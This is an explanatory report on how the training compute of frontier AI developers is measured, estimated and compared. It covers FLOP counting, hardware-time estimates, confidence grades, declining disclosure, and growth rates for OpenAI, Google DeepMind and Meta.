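# Training-compute growth across frontier AI developers: how it compares and why it differs

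## Training compute and how its growth is expressed

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers track it because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, calls it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing roughly 4x a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak in the 1980s (2x a year) or human genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015 (3.3x a year). That estimate is for the whole field, and individual companies' rates may differ because they started at different times, get their chips in different ways and divide them differently between building models and serving customers.

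### Runs, chips and fleets

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have decimal places. A FLOP count measures total computation and is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

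A developer uses these operations in a training run, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, step by step to improve its outputs. Language models today are trained in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of data. Post-training then makes the model useful to people, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model's training compute is the total across both stages. It excludes the experiments that come before the final training run (the one that produces the released model), although the developer pays for those experiments too.

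Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. Much of the same hardware can be used for both training and inference, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of running the model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, is an extreme early example. Epoch AI points out that most of its training compute went into simulating games to generate data.

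A developer's compute fleet is all the AI chips it owns, rents or receives from a parent company at a given time. Fleets mix chips of very different speeds, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Fleet size is usually expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a chip with an on-paper top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The conversion divides another chip's top 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower and counts as roughly two-thirds of an H100.

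This measures theoretical capacity. It doesn't account for how quickly chips can fetch data from memory or exchange it with each other, or show whether the chips are busy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines "used" compute as compute at a developer's disposal, including chips that may sometimes sit idle.

Companies more often disclose the size of their fleets in megawatts or gigawatts of power, and growth in power understates growth in computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that the chips used for training delivered about 1.28x more operations per watt each year between 2010 and 2024. If a fleet's power tripled in a year and its average chip improved at that rate, the fleet's computing speed would rise about 3.8x.

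### The developers and their chips

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents virtually all of its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware. In November 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had added another supplier, under a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also rents, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has further contracts with SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Around the end of September 2026, it began signing leases for what it calls Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them. Anthropic is still renting under this arrangement, but it depends less on cloud companies that compete with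 it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works mainly on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google is probably the world's largest owner of AI compute, with about a quarter of the total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. DeepMind can use only part of it, because Google also rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and needs others for search and advertising. Meta Superintelligence Labs similarly shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta has also begun to rent some capacity from cloud companies. SpaceXAI, known as xAI until Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired it, relies mostly on chips that SpaceX owns at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Since 2026, SpaceX has also had contracts to rent part of Colossus to Anthropic and Google.

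The compute available to the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives a single total for chips sold to Chinese companies and excludes smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so even a good count of the chips they own would not show how much compute any one developer has available.

The relevant measure for comparing developers is how much compute each can use. Ownership affects how quickly that amount can change and who else has a claim to the same chips.

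### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year. Because growth compounds, small differences in growth factor lead to large differences in compute. After three years, a developer growing its compute 5x a year has multiplied it by 125, while one growing 4x a year has multiplied it by 64.

The same growth can be expressed as a doubling time. At a growth factor of g, the quantity after m months is g^(m/12) times what it was at the start. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for m gives:

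doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 gives the time for a tenfold rise.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 25 months | 27x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 20 months | 64x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 17 months | 125x |

The annual growth factor between two models is the ratio of the later model's training compute to the earlier one's, raised to the power of 1/t, where t is the number of years between them. OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in late May 2020 and took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-4 came 2.8 years later and took about 67 times as much, so compute grew by a factor of 67^(1/2.8), or about 4.5x, a year. To check its trend, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year would give a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and growth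 of 5x would give 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 falls between the two.

A growth rate calculated from only two models is unreliable, however, so the usual practice is to fit a line through many models and report an interval around the result. These intervals can be very wide. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Those bounds correspond to doubling times of over 20 months and about three and a half months. When two developers' rates differ by less than the intervals around them, the difference may be only noise.

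Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same amount, usually ten. On an ordinary axis, a chart ten centimetres tall that fitted the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, would show GPT-3 as a bar about half a millimetre high. On a logarithmic axis, growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line whose slope shows that factor, and a change of pace appears as a bend. Two developers that grow equally fast from different levels have parallel lines. The developer with the highest line is often not the one with the steepest.

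The difference between how fast a developer's training compute grows and how much it uses is clearest in catch-up growth, the fast growth of a developer that started far below the largest runs of its time. Language models as a class went through it. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but that growth for the largest of them slowed to about 5x a year from around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. A company founded in 2023, as xAI was, can likewise increase its compute faster in its first years than an established rival could, while still training smaller models.

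### From the fleet to the run

A developer's fleet and its largest training run are linked by a simple identity:

compute of a run = usable operations per second of the fleet × share of the fleet given to the run × duration of the run

The word "usable" is there because chips never sustain their theoretical speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. With the 16-bit numbers Meta used, an H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole run. Epoch AI puts the run at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 40% of that. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, and large runs are interrupted. An H100 is also about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a fleet's size in H100e, which is based on 8-bit speed, overstates what the fleet can do in a 16-bit run.

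The three terms are multiplied together, so their growth factors are too. Suppose a developer's fleet grows from 100,000 to 400,000 H100e in a year, while the share it gives to its largest run falls from 20% to 10%. The largest run then uses 40,000 H100e, up from 20,000. If run length and chip utilization stay the same, the largest run's compute grows 2x that year, a doubling time of 12 months, while the fleet grows 4x, a doubling time of 6 months.

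In 2024, Epoch AI used the same kind of arithmetic to estimate how much power a training run might need in 2030. It expected chips to become 4x more energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to bring another 2x, and longer runs to spread the work over 3x the time. Together, these would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24. A run with 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would then need about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts.

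The share is the hardest of the identity's three terms to observe from outside. Developers seldom publish it, and their disclosures usually separate research and training from inference without isolating any single run. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and training took more than half, but most of that went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs.

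Anthropic's spending moved the other way. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving customers took at most 44% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. These are shares of spending, and the filing does not show how the company divides its chips between training, research and serving. Still, they suggest that the growth of a developer's largest training run cannot be reliably inferred from the growth of its chip fleet, or the reverse.

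Share and duration also have ceilings, while fleet size has no comparable limit. No run can take more than 100% of a fleet. Training runs have been getting longer by about 20% a year since 2010, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to exceed a year, because a developer that spends that long on one model misses out on better methods developed in the meantime. Extending Llama's 72-day run to a full year would give a one-time increase in compute of about five times. A developer can therefore increase the compute of its largest run faster than its fleet grows for a while, by using a larger share of its chips or training for longer, but over many years that compute can grow only about as fast as the fleet's usable speed.

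### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Developers have a measured reason to expect something in return for more compute. A language model in pre-training predicts text, and researchers can score its predictions on passages it has not seen. When they train a series of models of different sizes and plot that error against training compute, the points tend to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is the formula for such a curve, and a common form is:

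L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the prediction error and C is the training compute. E is the error that remains however much compute one adds, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants a and b to the measurements. Similar formulas relate the error to model size and the amount of data.

Returns diminish steeply. If b is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the part of the error above the floor by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times the compute. A million is roughly twenty doublings, which would take ten years at 4x a year. Steady progress along such a curve requires multiplying compute repeatedly, because adding a fixed amount each year soon achieves very little.

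A scaling law predicts an error score for one family of methods, over the range of sizes that researchers have tried. It does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given score. The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that enlarging known methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For that to be true, scaling laws must hold far beyond the range measured so far, and falling error must bring with it whatever general intelligence requires. Someone can accept every published scaling law and still reject the hypothesis, for instance because an excellent predictor of text might remain unable to learn a new job over several months as a person does.

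The historical record supports a claim somewhere between the scaling law and the scaling hypothesis. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to increases in scale. This is a much stronger claim than a curve of prediction errors, but it covers only past progress and leaves a third of it to other causes. Even without accepting the hypothesis, a developer has a commercial reason to buy chips and train a larger model if it expects the scaling law to hold for one more generation and customers to pay for the improvement.

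## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Developers rarely publish the compute of a training run, so outside researchers usually estimate it from other figures. They can calculate the number of operations that training requires from the model's size and the amount of data. They can also calculate the number of operations the hardware performed from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For a few models, the developer has published enough to do both, and the difference between the two results gives an idea of the error.

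### Counting operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer makes two passes through the model for each token. The forward pass produces a prediction. In it, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to correct the model. It needs two calculations for each layer of the network: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the values entering the layer, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

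training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The formula ignores the arithmetic used to update the parameters, which is small because each update covers a large batch of tokens.

The formula is less accurate where the number of operations isn't proportional to the number of parameters. The table that converts tokens into numbers contains parameters but needs no arithmetic, since the computer only looks values up. Attention, which relates each token to the others in a passage, includes operations that involve no parameters, and the number of these operations grows with the length of the passage.

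A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. The formula should count only the active parameters, meaning those each token passes through. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times as much. If a developer publishes only the total parameter count of such a model, that is not enough to estimate its training compute.

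### Counting hardware time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Developers often report the first two terms together as GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications and depends on the number format. Utilization is the share of that peak used for useful training calculations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute fills gaps in its database of models, puts utilization at around 30–50% for large training runs.

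The documentation uses ImageGPT, a set of image models that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example. OpenAI said that one of the models, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and 16-bit numbers. That number format was likely for a large company at the time, and it gives the chip a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. The resulting estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the utilization and number format were guesses. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information for either method.

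### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published the inputs for both methods for its Llama 3.1 405B model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. All the parameters are active for every token, so the operation count is simple:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The team's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

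For the hardware side, Meta gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s in the model's documentation, and Nvidia gives the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers as 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP per second) = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two methods agree if utilization was 34.5%.

That is close to what Meta measured. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that utilization was 38–43% while the job was running, depending on the stage of training, and that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying the two gives at least 34–39% overall. The lost time came largely from breakdowns. The chips work in step, so one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unplanned.

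The calendar length of a run is a less reliable input than its GPU-hours. The rougher estimate of about 40% utilization assumes 16,000 chips running for 72 days, but that many chips would need about 80 days to reach 30.84 million GPU-hours. Meta says only that it used "up to" 16,000 chips and lists one configuration with half that number.

An outsider who knew the GPU-hours but had to guess utilization between 30% and 50% would estimate between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at worst about 1.45 times the operation count. Guessing the wrong number format would cause a larger error, because the H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

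The operation count isn't exact either. Nvidia's example counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each 8,192-token training sequence of this model, about 9% more per token than the formula gives. Attention accounts for most of the difference. Meta also describes a later stage of training on long passages, with about 800 billion tokens. If the 15.6 trillion excludes them, they add another 5%, or somewhat more with the extra attention. For a run as well documented as this one, the uncertainty is perhaps 10–20%.

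### When a developer publishes neither

Few of the largest models come with documentation like Llama's, so the compute of most has to be estimated in other ways. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and gave the basis for each estimate.

Some estimates still use the hardware formula but take its inputs from outside the developer's technical reports. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports of the chips used and the training time. For xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, it used the training time, the available hardware, and published material and statements by xAI and Musk.

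Dividing the cost of a training run by the hourly price of a chip gives an estimate of the chip-hours used. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, using prices from the cloud company Scaleway. The estimate is only as reliable as the cost figure, and developers tend to be vague about costs. For example, comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from this, a ninefold spread.

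An estimate based on a comparison between two models is affected by uncertainty about both. The start-up Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, which performed worse, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to the same figure.

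When no other information is available, training compute can be estimated from benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fitting in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value.

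The error for DeepSeek-V2 points to a bias in the method, which overestimates compute for developers that get more performance out of each operation. Developers also become more efficient over time, so comparing a recent model with older ones overestimates its compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra inference raises their scores.

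### Confidence grades and their effect on growth rates

Epoch AI grades each record in its database by how far off it could be. The ranges are meant as 90% confidence intervals.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | The developer reports the figures, or only utilization is a guess |
| Likely | 10x either way | Further details are missing, such as the number format |
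| Speculative | 31x either way | Chips and training time are themselves credible guesses |

Epoch AI's confidence grades are judgements, and it doesn't apply them uniformly. Its documentation cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but its list of large models gives GPT-4 the middle of three similar grades. A grade also reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so the compute may be better known than the grade suggests.

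The ranges are wide enough to hide many differences in growth. Suppose two models came out two years apart, and their estimates imply growth of 4x a year. If both estimates are graded Confident and their errors are independent, the 90% range for the annual growth factor is about 1.8x to 8.7x. If both are graded Likely, it is 0.8x to 20x, which doesn't rule out a decline. With four years between the models, the range for two Likely estimates narrows to 1.8x to 9x.

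Errors may also cancel when an analyst compares two models. Overestimating utilization by the same proportion for both, for example, doesn't affect the growth rate. Errors are less likely to cancel when the estimation method changes between models, as it does for OpenAI. The company published the size and training data of GPT-3, but Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from hardware reports and GPT-4o's from benchmark scores.

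### What the estimates leave out

Both methods were designed for a model that learns by predicting text that already exists, and parts of modern training don't fit that description.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes the usual 6. If the model produces many attempts and learns from only a few, generation can use most of the compute. Llama 3.1's post-training also discarded most of what the model generated, though it was not strictly reinforcement learning. The model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, and Meta kept the best. An estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves out all of this compute, and one based on GPU-hours includes it only if the developer's figure covers post-training.

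Epoch AI's database records the compute of fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, in a separate column. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the data, describes a field for this post-training compute. Anyone who compares models by the main column alone may therefore assign the same compute to a base model and to a version of it that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, raises a similar problem. The formula counts a synthetic token the same as one from the web, leaving out the compute used to generate it. If a 405-billion-parameter model writes a token and an 8-billion-parameter model trains on it, generating the token takes 810 billion FLOP, about 17 times the 48 billion used to train on it. A developer can spread the generation compute across several models by reusing the text, but then it is unclear which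 model's total should include it.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". Meta made Llama-3.2-1B partly in this way, using outputs from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models in pre-training (*AdditiveLLM*, 2025). *UberWeb* estimates the small model's training compute at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, based on 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. If both teachers processed all 9 trillion tokens, running them would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 times as much, and that excludes the compute used to train them. Epoch AI counts the pre-training of a base model when a developer builds directly on it, but a teacher isn't part of the student, so the formula leaves out its compute. A developer that distils one very large model into smaller products can therefore appear to have hardly scaled up when judged only by those products.

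Estimates also leave out abandoned work, because the convention is to count only the final version of a system. Each small experiment adds little. The largest of the runs that Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B took 10²² FLOP, less than 0.03% of the final run. The omission is much larger when a developer drops a full-scale model. Epoch AI's 2025 list included Llama 4 Behemoth, at a preliminary 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Meta was still training it. If a developer abandons a model at that stage, it has already used most of the compute, but there is no released model to count.

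### The decline in disclosure

In 2022, researchers could still compile the size, training data and compute of leading models from published figures. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what the formula gives. It has the same details for Google's LaMDA and for Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, which was then a separate laboratory within Google's parent company. The paper also gives the size and compute of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time.

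Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, finds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration used to estimate compute for several of the most resource-intensive systems. It also reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

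The AI Index doesn't say when each company stopped publishing the inputs needed to estimate compute, but Epoch AI's list narrows down the dates. OpenAI had stopped by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google by the release of Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI estimated Gemini Ultra's compute by combining benchmark scores with what was known of the hardware. Anthropic's entries begin with Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, and none relies on a published parameter or token count. Meta was still publishing all the inputs in July 2024. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI calls for a general norm of disclosure, arguing among other things that it would help separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms.

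The AI Index presents it as somewhat reassuring that training compute "can be estimated independently". I put less weight on this, for reasons I give in the rest of the chapter.

The estimates in the AI Index's charts come from Epoch AI, whose methods work best with the details that developers now withhold. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but the AI Index says this probably understates real growth, because the developers of some of the largest models no longer disclose them. It also warns that its comparison of American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated", since the American developers have not reported their compute.

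Uneven disclosure can distort a comparison between companies. In Epoch AI's list, the compute estimates for nine of the 33 models have the highest precision grade, and those models come from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection and three Chinese developers. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has an estimate with that grade. A ranking of growth rates would therefore compare fairly precise figures for some companies with rough ones for the three that are often in the lead.

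Eight models on the list have no numerical compute estimate, only a judgement that they probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. All eight are from OpenAI or Google, and they include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trend line fitted to the numerical estimates leaves these models out, so if they used more training compute than their predecessors, the line understates how fast the two companies' training compute grew.

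Secrecy can also cause a company's training compute to be overestimated. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V2 for its compute to be counted directly. Without those details, the benchmark method would have given an estimate 4.6 times the actual amount. If an equally efficient developer published nothing, a similar overestimate would go uncorrected.

Epoch AI often fills gaps in its estimates with what it knows about a company's hardware. It judged that o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the threshold partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had enough chips to train at that scale. This is reasonable for judging a single model, but an estimate based on a company's chips can't be used to tell whether its training runs grew faster or slower than its stock of chips.

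## Growth rates of OpenAI, Google and Meta to 2024

Two studies compare the growth of training compute at OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) measured how much each company's largest training run had grown by mid-2023, which works out at about 4.3x a year for Google and 10x for OpenAI and Meta. A 2024 study by Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to each company's largest models up to May 2024. Its rates are closer together, at about 5x a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x for Meta. Both studies were done by Epoch AI researchers using its database, so the differences come mainly from the methods and from which models each study included.

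### Comparing the first and last runs

Cottier and colleagues tracked the largest training run over time at each of the ten companies with the largest publicly announced runs as of June 2023. The compute used in Google's largest run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, and in OpenAI's and Meta's about a million-fold in six. By comparison, the average training compute of notable AI systems grew about 4,000-fold in six years. The Google figure excludes DeepMind, which the researchers counted separately because it had long operated with considerable independence.

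Taking the root for the number of years gives the annual growth factors:

Google: (10⁷)^(1/11) ≈ 4.3

OpenAI and Meta: (10⁶)^(1/6) = 10

Notable systems: 4,000^(1/6) ≈ 4.0

By this measure, Google's training compute grew at roughly the same rate as the field's, while OpenAI's and Meta's grew about 2.5 times as fast each year. But the calculation uses only two models per company. If the estimate for GPT-4 were wrong by a factor of ten, OpenAI's growth would be 6.8x or 14.7x a year instead of 10x.

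The choice of the first model can affect the growth rate even more. On Epoch AI's current list of notable models, OpenAI's record effectively begins in August 2017 with a system that played the video game Dota 2, at 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training compute grew 35,000-fold from that system to GPT-4, or 6.5x a year. Starting instead with GPT-1, which came less than ten months later and took only 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, gives 1.2 million-fold growth, or about 18x a year.

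Meta's growth rate is similarly sensitive to the choice of starting model. The list includes two Meta models published 13 days apart in the summer of 2017, the translation system ConvS2S and the image object detector RetinaNet. Growth to LLaMA-65B in February 2023 is 5.2x a year measured from ConvS2S and 9.5x a year measured from RetinaNet.

Google's growth rate is more stable because it covers 11 years rather than six, so an unusually small first model affects it less. Compute grew 12 million-fold, or 4.5x a year, between Google's first model on the list, in July 2012, and PaLM 2, in May 2023.

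### How the lead changed hands

Google's laboratories had the largest training runs for much of the 2010s, according to Cottier and colleagues. OpenAI, founded in 2015, soon matched the scale of DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, helped by a partnership with Microsoft, and by 2023 it held the record with GPT-4. The table, based on Epoch AI's list, shows the largest run each company had published by each date, in FLOP, with Google and DeepMind combined.

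| Date | Google and DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ (AlphaStar) | 6.7 × 10²² (OpenAI Five) | 2.1 × 10²² (XLM-RoBERTa) |
| End of 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ (AlphaStar) | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 2.1 × 10²² (XLM-RoBERTa) |
| End of 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ (FLAN 137B) | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 3.4 × 10²² (XLMR-XXL) |
| End of 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (Minerva) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (GPT-3.5) | 4.3 × 10²³ (OPT-175B) |
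| End of 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.1 × 10²³ (Llama 2-70B) |
| Mid-May 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4o) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ (Llama 3-70B) |

OpenAI took the lead in training compute from Google with GPT-3 in May 2020, but Google was ahead again by the end of 2021. GPT-4 put OpenAI back in front in March 2023, and Gemini Ultra returned the lead to Google nine months later.

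Each company's compute also grew in large steps. The compute used in OpenAI's largest training run barely increased for two and a half years after GPT-3, then rose about 62-fold in under four months with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A growth rate measured between two dates therefore depends heavily on which steps fall between them.

Meta's training runs consistently used less compute than the largest runs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the gap was smallest in May 2022, at about 6-fold. Meta released OPT-175B that month, four weeks after Google released PaLM, which had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the current list, LLaMA-65B narrowed the gap to about 5-fold in February 2023, and GPT-4 widened it to 38-fold less than three weeks later. According to the 2023 study, Meta's largest run grew by about the same factor as OpenAI's over six years but was still far smaller.

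These comparisons cover only published systems. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained larger models in private, though they expect any omissions to have little effect on who led.

### Fitting a line to each company's models

Epoch AI's 2024 study uses many models per company. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time, a method known as log-linear regression:

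log₁₀ C = a + b × t

The fitted line is log₁₀ C = a + bt, where C is a model's training compute and t is its publication date in years. The values of a and b are those that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the models. The annual growth factor is 10^b, so a slope of 0.7 means about 5x a year. Because the distances are measured in log compute, a model with twice the compute the line predicts is as far from the line as one with half.

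Epoch AI counts a model only if it ranked among its company's ten largest when it came out, because including the many smaller models would blur the trend. This filter works less well for a company's early models, since the first ten qualify whatever their size. GPT-1 qualifies, for example, although it used about 3% as much compute as OpenAI's earlier Dota system. Small early models lower the start of the trend line, which can make growth look faster than it was for the company's largest training runs.

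Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to find out how much the result depends on which models are in the sample. It draws a new sample of the same size from the original models, allowing some to appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the line again. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 90% of the resulting growth rates forms the interval.

| Company | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
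|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Epoch AI labels Meta's interval as 90% in the text of the study but as 80% in a summary table. If the table is right, the 90% interval is wider than the one reported.

The intervals may also be too narrow in general, because the bootstrap treats each model as independent evidence. Epoch AI's list contains PaLM and three models that Google built on it: U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva. All four have nearly the same compute because they share one pre-training run. The bootstrap also does not correct for consistent bias, such as overestimating the compute of recent models after a company stops publishing details.

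These rates differ from the ones calculated from the 2023 study for several reasons. For OpenAI, the fit gives weight to large early runs outside the GPT series, such as OpenAI Five, another Dota system. When Epoch AI used only the main GPT models, it found growth of 10.9x a year, close to the 10x from the 2023 study. That fit uses only five models and has an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x, so Epoch AI considers the broader sample more representative.

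The 2024 study's Google data include DeepMind's models from before the 2023 merger and extend to Gemini Ultra, which came out after the 2023 study's cutoff. Meta's fit begins about two years before the 2023 study's six-year period and ends about a year after it. Epoch AI left out Anthropic because the company was newer and had released few models.

### Whether the fitted rates differ

Meta's fitted growth is the fastest of the three, but its interval overlaps with theirs. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so a better test is to put an interval around the ratio of the two rates.

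If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, each rate's standard error is half the width of its 90% interval, measured in natural logarithms, divided by 1.645. This gives about 0.23 for Meta and 0.14 for Google. The difference between the rates is:

ln 7.1 − ln 4.9 ≈ 0.37

The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.23² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.27. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time.

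| Comparison | Ratio of growth factors | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta to Google DeepMind | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| Meta to OpenAI | 1.3 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
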